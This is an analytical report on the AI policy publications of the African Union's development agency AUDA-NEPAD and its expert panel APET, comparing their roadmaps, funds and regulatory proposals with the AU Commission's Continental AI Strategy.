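# AUDA-NEPAD's publications on artificial intelligence in Africa

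## What is AUDA-NEPAD, and what has it published on AI?

AUDA-NEPAD is the development agency of the African Union (AU), the organisation of Africa's 55 states. It is based in Midrand, near Johannesburg, and runs and supports programmes in fields such as infrastructure, skills, food security and technology to advance Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan. It also publishes policy advice on artificial intelligence (AI). AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), an expert panel it helps to run, have issued a white paper on regulating and adopting AI and two versions of an AI roadmap: a draft in February 2024 and a later text in February 2025. The other main publications are a 2021 APET report and a joint paper on AI and work.

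### The agency and its panel

The double name comes from the agency's history. AUDA-NEPAD traces itself to July 2001, when African heads of state met in Lusaka and founded the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD), a programme of renewal with a secretariat in Midrand. In 2010 the AU absorbed that secretariat as a planning and coordinating agency. In July 2018 the AU Assembly, where heads of state make the Union's most important decisions, decided to make it a development agency with "its own legal identity", in the words of *STC Adopts African Union Development Agency-NEPAD Statute* (2019). The AU's Executive Council, a body of ministers, adopted the statute in Niger a year later.

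Under its mandate, set out in *The African Union Development Agency-NEPAD*, AUDA-NEPAD coordinates and carries out priority regional and continental projects. It also advises member states and regional bodies, helps them build capacity, and raises money. Its writing on AI policy is part of its advisory role. The mandate does not give the agency power to make rules.

AUDA-NEPAD is separate from the African Union Commission, which is the AU's secretariat in Addis Ababa. According to the African Union's *The AU Commission*, the Commission's functions include representing the Union, initiating proposals for the AU's organs and implementing their decisions. The African Union describes AUDA-NEPAD as the "implementing arm" for Agenda 2063. The Commission, rather than AUDA-NEPAD, prepared the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which the Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, though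 three AUDA-NEPAD staff members contributed to it.

The agency has grown quickly, at least by its own figures. New African's *From vision to delivery* (2026), an article in the magazine's section for partners, puts its programme portfolio at more than $300 million, up from about $30 million four years earlier, with a target of $1 billion by 2029. The agency answers to a committee of 33 African leaders and the chairpersons of the regional economic communities, blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa through which the AU coordinates policy. (An outdated page on the AU's own site has that committee closing in January 2018.)

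APET dates from 2016 and grew out of a request to the NEPAD Agency (now AUDA-NEPAD) for a system of expert advice on new technologies. The request came from the heads of state, according to AUDA-NEPAD's page on the panel, or from an AU technical committee on education, science and technology, according to the white paper. In December 2016 Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then chairperson of the AU Commission, appointed ten experts. The panel surveyed the field and chose ten technologies to study, including AI, gene drives, microgrids, 3D printing and water purification.

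The breadth of that list helps explain the panel's membership. Its chair, Yaye Kène Gassama, is a former Senegalese minister of scientific research, and the other members come from fields such as medical research, agricultural genetics and energy engineering. No member's listed affiliation is an AI laboratory, so the panel has relied on outside researchers and its secretariat for its work on AI. AUDA-NEPAD and the AU Commission jointly staff the secretariat, which researches, writes and compiles the reports, but the conclusions formally belong to the panel's members.

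### The publications by date

- August 2021: AUDA-NEPAD's *AI for Africa* (2021), a technology report by APET.
- June 2023 on the imprint page, 29 February 2024 in public: the white paper, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024).
- February 2024: the 2024 draft roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Africa*, Draft 1.0, for the years 2024 to 2033.
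- June 2024: Microsoft Research's *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (2024), a white paper that the agency wrote jointly with Microsoft and others.
- February 2025: the 2025 roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025-2030*.

The APET secretariat also writes a blog that sometimes covers AI. AUDA-NEPAD's *Can Africa Accelerate A Post COVID-19 Socio-Economic Transformation...?* (2020) discusses AI as a means of recovering from the pandemic. AUDA-NEPAD's *A New Dawn* (2023), a more substantial post, deals with ethics. The secretariat urges member states to set up bodies to oversee AI, adopt codes of ethics and work on a common African legislative framework. It also wants AI ethics included in school and university curricula.

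AI4D's *Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Union Member States* describes an extended initiative that AUDA-NEPAD runs with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Barbara Glover, the programme officer named in nearly all these documents, leads the work. The initiative aims to help member states use AI responsibly in health, education, food systems and climate work.

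### The 2021 report

*AI for Africa* is the panel's first long publication on AI. APET, its secretariat and a group of African researchers wrote it, and the universities of Cape Town and Pretoria were well represented on the drafting team. They wanted to persuade governments that AI can serve Agenda 2063 and to give them some guidance on policy, skills and investment. The executive summary relies on projections it does not identify to claim that AI could double the growth rate of African economies by 2035, which is weak evidence for so large a claim.

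The recommendations are more definite. The panel wanted AI policies in at least 30 African countries within five years, 400 new African PhDs in AI, data science and related fields over the same period, and an AI centre of excellence in every country by 2030. It also proposed an AU institute to coordinate national AI efforts, an idea repeated in the white paper. It warned governments against copying regulatory frameworks from the global North that do not address African needs.

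The 2021 report covers risk briefly. The panel acknowledges predictions that AI will destroy jobs or escape human control, but classes them as misperceptions and replies that such thinking overlooks the benefits. It adds that AI with general human ability will take some time to arrive.

The English text and AUDA-NEPAD's French edition (2021) are both dated August 2021. The public launch seems to have come much later, since Abdelmonem Fawzi in the *Egyptian Gazette* still expected it in December 2022. The white paper has a similar gap between its printed date and its launch.

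### When did the white paper appear?

The document is dated June 2023 on its imprint page, but AUDA-NEPAD presented it to the public on 29 February 2024. Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy, lists its copy under April 2024.

The dates are compatible if they mark different events. June 2023 looks like the date of a manuscript. The book number on the imprint page is blank, and the secretariat wrote in *A New Dawn* that APET "is formulating" a continental strategy. That post cites a web article from 27 July 2023, so it was written at least a month after the imprint date. April 2024 is probably when Digital Watch filed its copy. The best single date of publication is 29 February 2024.

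The wording of *A New Dawn* also suggests that APET thought it was writing the AU's AI strategy. The white paper's imprint page still calls the text "this Continental Strategy", and its list of abbreviations includes ACSA, for an African Union AI continental strategy. In the 2024 draft roadmap, ACSA awkwardly stands for the agency's own continental roadmap, and the subtitle describes the document only as a contribution "towards a continental AU strategy on AI". The panel seems to have scaled back its aim between the two documents, from writing the AU's strategy to contributing to it, although the imprint page of the 2025 roadmap again uses the phrase "this Continental Strategy".

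### How the main texts were made

The drafting began with expert meetings, which APET had been holding since 2021. Fawzi mentions one in Dakar on a continental AI strategy. At the launch, Glover spoke of two years of collaborative work on the white paper and roadmap. AUDA-NEPAD says in *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa* that more than 50 experts contributed. The white paper's acknowledgements list only 39 different people: ten panel members, eight members of the secretariat and 21 outside researchers. The remaining experts presumably took part in the consultations without being credited.

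Those 21 include start-up founders, people at the United Nations Population Fund and the Mozilla Foundation, and academics from Ghana, Uganda, Botswana, Malawi, Nigeria and Senegal. Several had worked on the 2021 report, including Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Darlington Akogo of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI. The white paper therefore drew on far more AI expertise than the panel's membership alone would suggest.

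Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, gave financial support to both the white paper and the roadmap, according to its *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*. That publication presents the white paper partly as a template for governments that need help with their own policies.

AUDA-NEPAD unveiled the two documents on 29 February 2024 at its AI Dialogue, an event that included a webinar. Aggrey Ambali, a senior adviser at the agency, opened the event and went through the roadmap's six headings, which run from skills and data to monitoring. Much of the programme had little to do with either document. The AU had made 2024 its year of education, and a panel discussed robotics and AI in schools. During that discussion, Josiah Mugambi of the firm Ele-vate AI cautioned against stifling the technology with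 premature regulation. The organisers also opened a competition for innovators aged 15 to 35, with three prizes in each of ten categories, worth $100,000 in total.

Glover asked experts anywhere in the world to comment on the two documents, and the agency put both online with a feedback form and promised short surveys. IDRC expected several months of further consultation with policymakers, funders, academics and large technology companies through workshops, interviews and email.

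It is hard to tell how much this changed. The 2025 roadmap covers a shorter period than the 2024 draft and now describes itself as a companion to the AU's strategy. But it credits the same 27 researchers, including a panel member and five people from the earlier secretariat, and its acknowledgements name nobody new from the comment round. The 2024 draft was credited to APET and its secretariat, while in the 2025 roadmap the agency describes itself as the developer, working under the panel's guidance.

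### Who wrote the future-of-work paper?

AUDA-NEPAD co-wrote the *White Paper on AI and the Future of Work in Africa*. According to the paper, by O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues, it came out of a workshop in Nairobi on 3 November 2023. The organisers included staff of Microsoft Research, Microsoft Philanthropies, the University of Pretoria and Oxford University. Glover, the third listed author, represented NEPAD there. Xinhua's *Africa urged to embrace AI to drive development, empower continent's workforce* credited the paper to AUDA-NEPAD alone, and Digital Policy Alert's *African Union Development Agency adopted White Paper for AI* records an adoption on 4 June 2024. However, AUDA-NEPAD's blog post on the paper, *AI And The Future Of Work In Africa* (2024), describes a cross-organisational team that included the APET secretariat, and doesn't mention a formal adoption. "Adopted" is therefore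 best read as a loose word for "released".

The paper discusses how generative AI, which produces text and images, may affect African economies, jobs, workers and home-grown AI tools. It identifies possible gains in productivity and a risk to routine work. It recommends investment in digital infrastructure and training, policies that include informal workers and speakers of African languages, and tools that Africans design for African conditions. The agency highlighted two figures that indicate the difficulty: only half of African countries have computer skills in the school curriculum, compared with 85% worldwide, and up to 85% of African workers are in the informal sector, which employers' training schemes seldom reach.

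Microsoft took part in a paper on how Africa should use AI, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI products. One contributor, Joseph Berkoh of the Ghanaian firm Fixxies Technologies, said he joined to ask how open multinational technology companies were to involving local people in decisions about their AI work in Africa. Another contributor, Charlette N'Guessan, pointed out that most generative models come from the English-speaking global North and may represent African realities badly. Both had also worked on APET's white paper.

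### What legal weight do the documents have?

AUDA-NEPAD's publications on AI are not binding. The agency has a mandate to advise and to run projects, APET serves as a think tank, and only the member states can turn a recommendation into national law. The 2024 draft roadmap states that its findings are "entirely those of the authors" and that the agency and the member states do not necessarily share them. The 2021 report has the same disclaimer. The imprint pages of the white paper and the 2025 roadmap omit it, but this does not imply that these two documents have a higher status. In the white paper the agency offers "policy options" and invites governments to act on them, and it presents the 2025 roadmap as a "complementary resource".

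APET's advice can gain political backing from the AU's heads of state. The panel submits a report to the chairperson of the AU Commission, who passes it through the AU's subsidiary bodies to the heads of state at their summit. In January 2018, they endorsed the recommendations of the panel's first three reports, which covered gene drives against malaria, drones in farming, and microgrids. AUDA-NEPAD's page on the panel lists AI in a later group of technologies still under analysis.

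## How do the roadmaps plan to build skills, computing, funding and oversight?

The 2024 draft and the 2025 roadmap propose much the same programme. The draft has 56 numbered recommendations from APET, most of them addressed to "African countries" in general. For the 2025 roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD cut much of the explanation, turned the proposals into short bulleted lists, added a phased timetable and a division of roles, and expanded the material on monitoring. The roadmap looks more like a plan, but it has fewer numerical targets.

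Both texts have six strategic pillars: skills, infrastructure and data, conditions for developing and using AI, the economic climate, partnerships, and monitoring. The executive summary of the 2025 roadmap counts only five because it puts investment under partnerships. The contents page and the body keep the economic climate as a separate pillar, so the difference looks like an editing slip that doesn't affect the substance.

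### The six pillars

In its first recommendation on skills, in 2024, the panel asked governments to identify the jobs that AI was likely to automate, retrain the people who held them, and support those people with unemployment benefits or wage subsidies. It also proposed micro-credentials, short qualifications that let people from other fields move into AI without a full degree. These had to be cheap and match what employers needed, and people could earn them online or at community colleges. The panel also wanted data literacy in the curriculum from preschool onwards, and an open-source platform with courses and tutorials in several African languages. To support all this, it proposed an African AI Research Institute working in several countries and an African Digital Entrepreneurial Institute to train, mentor and fund founders.

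In 2025 the agency kept the curriculum reform and online courses. It added apprenticeships, teacher training, research grants for projects led by women, and incentives for African experts abroad to invest at home. It dropped micro-credentials, the two named institutes and the income support. The loss of income support is probably the most serious omission, because the 2025 text includes reskilling for displaced workers but no income while they retrain.

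The 2024 draft sets a 2030 deadline for African countries to have high-performance computing centres that run on green energy. These centres pool many processors for heavy work such as training AI models. Backup generators and cloud services would cover power cuts. Experts had told the panel that building data centres was impractical unless governments also dealt with unreliable electricity, the weak market for data and the risk that the centres would be half empty. AUDA-NEPAD therefore suggested that countries share regional centres and find out what banks, telecoms companies and online retailers would need before they stored data locally. Another idea was to negotiate with Meta for access to its data centres and cables around the continent.

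AUDA-NEPAD's 2025 version still proposes solar, wind and hydroelectric power, and adds off-grid storage and micro-grids. It omits the warning about demand, although an underused computing centre still needs power and staff. Neither roadmap gives a site, capacity or price for any centre.

The proposals on data changed more. In 2024 the panel recommended synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real records, to work around the shortage of African datasets. Synthetic data can enlarge a small dataset, but it can't replace local records, because the generator has to learn local conditions from them. The 2025 text doesn't mention synthetic data and calls instead for national datasets and agreements on sharing data across borders, in line with the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area.

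Most of the non-regulatory proposals under the third pillar concern start-ups. The panel wanted governments to exempt AI start-ups from corporate tax in their first years, pay for incubators, and give public bodies and companies an incentive to buy from African suppliers. Both versions also call for open-source tools and cheap or free training, so that access to AI does not depend on income. Both recommend public awareness campaigns, and the 2025 roadmap proposes using influencers as well as the media.

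The fourth pillar contains two investment funds, discussed later in this section, and two events. The first event is an annual African Union AI Challenge, modelled on DARPA, the American military research agency, with prizes from US$100,000 to US$2 million. The second is a trade show with "deal rooms" where start-ups would meet investors. Under the 2024 draft, the show would move between Africa's five regions and bring in US$1 billion of investment and 1,000 partnerships within five years. AUDA-NEPAD did not explain how it reached these figures, and the 2025 version omits both.

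The panel's boldest proposal on partnerships was that governments "mandate" that multinational firms open offices and research laboratories in Africa. Its executive summary suggested only that the AU "encourage" them. In 2025 the agency chose the softer approach, with tax breaks, co-funding and regulatory support for foreign investors, though one line still mentions requiring multinational corporations to invest in AI capacity-building. A country acting alone would struggle to enforce either demand because a firm could go to a neighbouring country instead, which may be why the panel also wanted a common policy framework.

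Monitoring moved from the national to the continental level. The 2024 draft mostly tells each country how to monitor its own strategy: set realistic deadlines, choose measurable indicators, attach a budget and record the risks. In 2025 AUDA-NEPAD proposed three instruments for the whole continent:

- An AU AI Readiness Index would assess each country's infrastructure, governance, research output and workforce, building on existing tools such as UNESCO's readiness assessment.
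- An online dashboard would track policies, investment and compliance.
- An annual report would summarise the results.

All three depend on governments sending in data, but the roadmap is unclear about where they should send it. One passage names the "AU STYIP Secretariat" and another names an "AU AI Secretariat".

### How did the approach to regulation change?

The panel's 2024 proposal relies on self-regulation. Each sector would have its own certification and codes of conduct, and companies would use self-assessment tools to check their compliance. A company that found a breach would report itself to the governing body. In return, it would get a lower penalty and other incentives, such as access to data auditing and renewal of its operating licence after a completed audit. AUDA-NEPAD based the model on medicine and law, particularly how those professions renew licences.

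The comparison is weak in one respect, because doctors and lawyers generally need a licence to practise, which the issuing body can take away. Most AI companies hold no such licence, and the draft does not name a body that would issue one.

Lower penalties for companies that report their own breaches also work only if those companies expect to be caught otherwise. If the full fine is US$100,000 and a company that keeps quiet has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, keeping quiet costs it US$10,000 on average. On money alone, it should report itself only if the reduced fine is below US$10,000, a discount of more than 90%. The draft doesn't say how large the discount would be. Regular audits would raise the chance of being caught, so a smaller discount would be enough, but audits need inspectors, and part of the appeal of self-regulation is that it needs fewer of them.

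In the same draft, the panel recommended both self-regulation and a pan-African AI law that every country could adopt, with regulatory bodies to oversee development and use. The two can coexist if the law sets the duties and each industry polices its own compliance. But the panel didn't explain how they would fit together, or which body would have final authority if an industry's code was weaker than the law.

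In 2025 AUDA-NEPAD listed a fuller set of tools. They appear as separate bullet points, but they fit together roughly in this order:

1. A government places each AI application in a high-, medium- or low-risk class, and the class determines how closely regulators supervise it.
2. Developers meet certification standards before they release a system.
3. Start-ups can first test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting with relaxed or adapted rules.
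4. Transparency audits check whether automated decisions are fair, unbiased and explainable.
5. A national AI council oversees policy and advises the government.
6. An AI Governance Advisory Council gives expert advice across the continent on ethics, risk and the alignment of national rules.

This is closer to the European Union's AI Act, which the agency lists among its models. But unlike the Act, which defines high-risk uses and bans some practices, the roadmap has no banned category and no criteria for sorting applications into its three classes. A government could put a system for screening welfare claims in any of them. It is also unclear whether certification would be compulsory, because the roadmap puts it under a heading about self-regulation but would require developers to comply before deployment.

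The agency keeps much of its 2024 approach. Sectors would still regulate themselves, now under "overarching AI regulations". The draft already included sandboxes, certification and early versions of the councils, with an AU council to advise governments and an ethics council in each country. The agency has dropped the comparison with doctors and lawyers and the lower penalties for self-reporting. It now asks for national rules that governments harmonise with one another, instead of a single pan-African law. This is more realistic for a union whose member states make their own laws, though harmonising 55 sets of rules is also slow.

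### The timetable and who is responsible

The 2024 draft covers ten years but doesn't divide them into phases. AUDA-NEPAD's 2025 roadmap has two phases and a longer-term vision. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2027, member states would write AI rules and set up sandboxes, universities would start AI courses, and pilot projects would begin in farming, education and health care. The investment fund and innovation grants would also start then.

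From 2028 to 2030, AI would spread through public services, including justice, taxation and procurement. Governments would expand digital identity systems with biometric authentication, which recognises people by features such as faces or fingerprints, and add blockchain-based citizen records and automated fraud detection. This phase also includes research hubs and AI for customs and cross-border trade. The ambitions for after 2030 are broader and include global leadership in ethical AI.

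The order of these steps is risky. The compliance frameworks for monitoring fairness and bias arrive in the same phase as the identity systems, and the regional councils that would oversee deployment come only after 2030. Data protection rules should exist before the identity systems do, since they belong to the first phase. But a biometric system that fails to recognise some citizens can cut them off from services, and correcting it after a national rollout is harder than testing it beforehand. The roadmap doesn't require such a test before the rollout.

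AUDA-NEPAD names itself the lead agency for implementation, gives the AU Commission and the regional economic communities the job of harmonising policy, and leaves adoption and regulation to national governments. These roles are broad, and the table shows that individual items are less well covered.

| Item in the 2025 roadmap | Owner | Budget | Measurable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI rules | Member states | None | None |
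| AI courses in higher education | Shared among several bodies | None | None |
| Pilots in farming, education and health | Not named | None | None; indicators to follow |
| AI Investment Fund | AUDA-NEPAD | US$200 million | Size of the fund only |
| AI Grant Fund | Not named | US$100 million | 70% to start-ups, 30% to research |
| AI Challenge | Not named | Prizes of US$100,000 to US$2 million | One contest a year |
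| Biometric digital identity | Member states, through their general role | None | None |
| Dashboard | AUDA-NEPAD, with the Commission, regional communities and national bodies | None | None |
| Readiness index | Not named | None | None |
| AI Governance Advisory Council | Not named | None | None |

AUDA-NEPAD lists measures to track, including the number of member states with an AI strategy and the share of GDP that goes to AI research, but sets no targets for them. It could have set some, because the 2024 draft quotes baseline figures from the 2022 edition of a government AI readiness index, in which North Africa averaged 38.59 points out of 100 and sub-Saharan Africa 29.38, against a world average of 44.61. The panel's 2021 report had set firm targets, including 400 new PhDs in five years.

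### How far would the money go?

The grant fund would spend US$100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. That is US$14 million a year for start-ups and US$6 million a year for research. If the money were split evenly among the 55 member states, each country would receive about US$255,000 a year for start-ups and US$109,000 for research. In practice, a fund would not divide its money evenly, and one that chose the strongest applicants would probably concentrate on a few countries with many start-ups.

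The investment fund would invest US$200 million in companies over the same five years, as equity or loans. In the 2024 draft, AUDA-NEPAD envisaged investments of US$500,000 to US$5 million each. Leaving aside management costs, the fund could make 400 investments at the smallest size, about seven per member state, or 40 at the largest, less than one per state.

The two texts are inconsistent about what the funds are for. One passage in the draft applies the 70/30 split to both funds, while its table applies it only to the grants. Another passage says an AI fund "currently stands at US$100 million", though everywhere else the fund is only a proposal. The body of the 2025 roadmap gives a figure only for the US$200 million fund, which is meant to support research and infrastructure as well as start-ups. The annex still lists both funds and reserves the larger one for equity and debt investment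 in companies. Basic research and public infrastructure seldom give an investor a return, so a fund that paid for them would have less to put into companies and less coming back to reinvest.

Neither roadmap prices a computing centre, so it is unclear how many centres the money would build. The funds can still be compared with other AI budgets. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) covers infrastructure, data, research and training in one country, and would cost about US$1.18 billion to carry out, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The two AU funds together would cover a quarter of that. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) reports US$17.5 million from the Gates Foundation for a single Rwandan programme, which is more than the grant fund would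 give start-ups across the continent in a year.

After the panel chose its figures, a summit in Kigali in April 2025 called for an Africa AI Fund of US$60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. The planned fund would be 200 times the size of the two planned AU funds combined.

The panel did not expect public money to pay for everything. The grants would lower the risk for private investors, and the investment fund would then help the recipients that survive to grow. Whether US$300 million is enough therefore depends on how much private money it attracts, which AUDA-NEPAD does not estimate. To match the cost of Kenya's strategy alone, each dollar in the funds would have to attract nearly three more.

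### Do the draft's examples of national policy hold up?

AUDA-NEPAD's 2024 draft gives two examples to show that African governments already back AI companies, but cites no source for either. It says that Rwanda has set up a US$100 million "AI for Good Fund" and that Kenya gives AI start-ups registered there a ten-year tax holiday. Government documents do not support either claim.

*The National AI Policy* (2023), a summary of Rwanda's policy from its Ministry of ICT and Innovation, does not contain the established US$100 million AI fund that the draft describes. It lists a feasibility study for a fund that would invest in AI start-ups alongside private investors, followed by the fund's creation. The US$100 million may come from the Rwanda Innovation Fund, which supports technology companies in general. *Rwanda Innovation Fund receives Frw 25 billion financing from AfDB* (2018), from Rwanda's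 Ministry of Finance and Economic Planning, records a US$30 million loan to establish that fund. According to The New Times' *Rwanda Innovation Fund starts financing ICT startups*, the fund's manager had to raise another US$70 million privately to reach a US$100 million target. The matching figure makes a mix-up plausible, but nothing confirms it. Even if the figure did come from there, the draft would be wrong to present it as an established AI fund, because it was a fundraising target for a general technology fund.

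Kenya offers a ten-year tax holiday to certain enterprises in export processing zones that manufacture goods only for export, followed by ten years at a 25% rate, according to Kenya Revenue Authority's *Investing in Kenya*. The government's investment site, Invest Kenya, gives the same rates. The tax authority's list of incentives includes none specific to AI, and an AI start-up would not qualify for the holiday merely by registering in Kenya.

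Kenya has since introduced a smaller tax break for start-ups. According to PwC's *Tax credits and incentives*, the Finance Act 2025 lets start-ups certified by Nairobi's international financial centre pay 15% corporate tax for three years and 20% for the next four. The 2025 roadmap still recommends tax incentives and national AI investment funds, but it no longer cites Rwanda or Kenya as precedents.

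## How do these documents fit with the African Union's AI strategy, and what has followed?

The Continental AI Strategy has a political standing that AUDA-NEPAD's roadmaps lack, because ministers of the member states endorsed it. The AU Commission wrote the strategy while AUDA-NEPAD was collecting comments on its own draft roadmap. In February 2025 AUDA-NEPAD presented its revised roadmap as the way to carry out the strategy. The roadmap adds detail on funding, but much of the rest overlaps with the strategy, and the two texts differ on who leads.

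### How the Commission wrote its strategy

The Commission's work towards a strategy began in 2019, when an AU committee on communications and ICT asked for a working group to study a common African position on AI. In November 2023 the same committee approved a conceptual framework for a strategy, which the Executive Council then endorsed, telling the Commission to speed up work on the full text. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft in May. The Executive Council adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra on 18–19 July 2024.

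Amani Abou-Zeid, then the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led the drafting of the strategy. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support. The May version, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), also credits it with financial support. The three AUDA-NEPAD staff members who contributed were Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam. The 2025 roadmap credits none of them, and the strategy does not credit Barbara Glover, who leads the agency's work on AI. AUDA-NEPAD worked on both documents, but apparently through different people, which may help to explain the overlap.

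The strategy's executive summary lists five focus areas: the benefits of AI, its risks, Africa's capabilities, cooperation, and investment. The body adds governance as a sixth. The priority sectors are farming, health, education and climate adaptation. Many of the proposed actions are preparatory, such as toolkits, forums, research and training for officials.

On governance, the Commission proposes that governments first enforce their existing laws on data protection, consumer rights, competition and similar subjects, amending them where necessary, and then look for gaps. Its examples of likely gaps include protection for gig workers, standards for government purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. Each country would set its priorities in a national strategy after public consultation. Independent institutions would oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give redress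 to people whose rights it violates.

The AU strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In 2025 and 2026 the AU and its member states would set up governance, write national strategies and raise money. A review would follow in 2027 and core projects would begin in 2028. The AU Commission was also to write a separate five-year implementation plan that allowed for differences between countries.

The strategy has no budget. The May draft had a sentence about the budget, but it gave the sum as "ZZZ million", a placeholder. The Commission dropped that sentence from the final version, along with a reference to an appendix of targets, indicators and costs.

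### Did AUDA-NEPAD's drafts shape the strategy?

AUDA-NEPAD published first, in February 2024, and offered its draft roadmap as a contribution to a continental strategy. But the African Union Commission already had its conceptual framework by then, so the two bodies were working in parallel.

The Commission does not cite the white paper or the draft roadmap in the strategy. Its survey of earlier African work includes only one AUDA-NEPAD publication, the 2021 APET report, along with a study by the African Development Bank and a blueprint by Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that promotes digital development. The 2021 report is also the only AUDA-NEPAD publication in the May draft's survey.

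The drafts may have influenced the strategy even though it doesn't cite them, since AUDA-NEPAD staff could have brought ideas from them into the task force that guided it. Shared proposals such as regulatory sandboxes are weak evidence either way, because they are common in AI policy around the world.

The clearest sign of borrowing is in AUDA-NEPAD's 2025 roadmap, which includes an African AI readiness index and an online dashboard. Both were in the Commission's May draft and stayed in the final strategy. AUDA-NEPAD moved from national to continental monitoring after that draft. The agency probably took the index and dashboard from the strategy, which would fit its description of the roadmap as a companion text.

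### Where the texts differ

Both bodies want stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, as well as national councils and sandboxes. The Commission gives more weight to public enforcement. It proposes registers that list the AI systems in use in a country, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. AUDA-NEPAD relies more on certification, audits and industry codes under general regulation. If an automated system wrongly refused someone a welfare payment, that person could learn from a register that the system exists and where to complain. An audit might find the fault, and AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap recommends liability laws, but it has no complaints procedure.

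The gap is wider on safety. The African Union strategy covers surveillance, election manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. It describes how military AI could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting an attack. One side raises its defences, the other responds in kind, and each response seems to confirm the prediction. The strategy proposes an expert group on peace and security, an annual safety conference and a centre of excellence to study such risks.

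They also propose a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups planning to build new, large-scale AI systems. The board would have limited reach because the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies that would not need to apply to it.

In the 2025 roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD mentions bias, privacy and cybersecurity but proposes nothing on military AI or election disinformation. It says its risk assessments should focus on gaps in regulation and shortages of computing power and skills. These are mostly obstacles to adopting AI, and a country could remove all of them and still deploy a harmful system. A government that planned from the roadmap alone would miss much of what the Commission said about the dangers of AI.

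The Commission argues that funding for African AI should come mainly from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own capabilities. It also wants a regional fund for responsible AI, with money from development funds, companies and philanthropists, but doesn't specify an amount. The May draft scheduled two forums on financing, for early 2025 and 2027, but the final text allows them at any time between 2025 and 2030.

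AUDA-NEPAD is more specific than the Commission about funding. It gives amounts for its two proposed funds and would place the larger one inside an African fund for education, science, technology and innovation. It would ask member states to contribute from their technology budgets and sovereign wealth funds. It also puts more effort into attracting global technology companies, which could bring in money sooner but fits less well with the Commission's aim of relying on African investors.

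### Who is in charge?

The strategy does not assign AUDA-NEPAD a role by name. It gives a central role to "the AU and its Implementing Agencies and Specialized Institutions", which presumably include AUDA-NEPAD, along with the regional economic communities, regional organisations and development partners. The Commission has more specific tasks, which are to "develop a 5 Year Implementation Plan", "mobilize financial resources" and coordinate Africa's part in global negotiations on AI. Member states have "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy.

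In the 2025 roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD claims a broad leading role. It would be the "primary coordinating agency responsible for driving AI strategy execution", while the Commission and the regional economic communities would become "Facilitators of Policy Harmonisation".

The strategy and the roadmap both leave national adoption to the member states, but they differ on the roles of AUDA-NEPAD and the AU Commission. The roadmap gives AUDA-NEPAD the leading role in raising money for AI across Africa, a task that the strategy gives to the Commission. There would be no conflict if AUDA-NEPAD only oversaw its own roadmap, which is the first duty it gives itself. The roadmap cites no decision by an AU organ that made AUDA-NEPAD the lead agency. Until such a decision exists, the title is the agency's own proposal, while the Commission's tasks come from the strategy, which the Executive Council adopted.

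| Task | Continental AI Strategy | 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Planning implementation | Commission writes a five-year plan | AUDA-NEPAD oversees its own roadmap |
| Raising money | Commission; a regional fund with no stated size | AUDA-NEPAD; two funds with stated sizes |
| Readiness index | African AI readiness index, no named owner | AU AI Readiness Index, no named owner |
| Dashboard | "The AU" | AUDA-NEPAD, with the Commission and others |
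| Expert advice | Advisory Board on AI and a regional ethics board | AI Governance Advisory Council |
| National strategies | Member states, with AU support | Member states, with AUDA-NEPAD support |

### Do the documents divide the work or duplicate it?

AUDA-NEPAD says that the Commission supplied a high-level policy framework and that the roadmap "translates high-level policy into actionable steps". This division of labour matches the mandates of the two bodies. The strategy also leaves room for a companion document, since it has no budget and defers the details to a later plan. It recommends that the AU empower existing institutions to help member states, instead of only creating new ones, and AUDA-NEPAD is an obvious candidate.

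Because the roadmap gives few budgets or targets for its milestones, it is seldom more actionable than the Commission's strategy. The strategy is sometimes more concrete, for example on what a public register should contain.

The index, the dashboard and the expert body also appear in both texts, and AUDA-NEPAD does not say whether its versions are the same as the Commission's. If the AU built both sets, a ministry with two or three people working on AI would have to report similar data twice. Two indexes could also give the same country different scores, and its government could quote the higher one.

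The timetables also differ. AUDA-NEPAD's first phase runs to the end of 2027, while the Commission planned to finish its own a year earlier and use 2027 for a review. A project that began late in AUDA-NEPAD's first phase would have few results in time for that review.

The two bodies' work therefore looks most like a division of labour on funding, where AUDA-NEPAD supplies figures that the Commission left out. Their work on monitoring and expert advice seems more like duplication. They could remove most of it by agreeing on one index, one dashboard and one advisory body.

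### How many countries now have a strategy?

When the Executive Council met in July 2024, the Commission counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Its May draft had counted five because it left out Algeria, whose strategy dates from 2021.

Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that Kenya and Nigeria now have plans too. Rwanda was already among the Commission's six, so at least eight of the AU's 55 member states have published plans. The true number may well be higher, because the Commission also listed ten countries, including Ghana, Ethiopia, Morocco and Tunisia, that were already working on AI policies in 2024. APET's 2021 target of AI policies in at least 30 countries within five years fell due in August 2026, but this minimum count is not enough to tell whether Africa met it.

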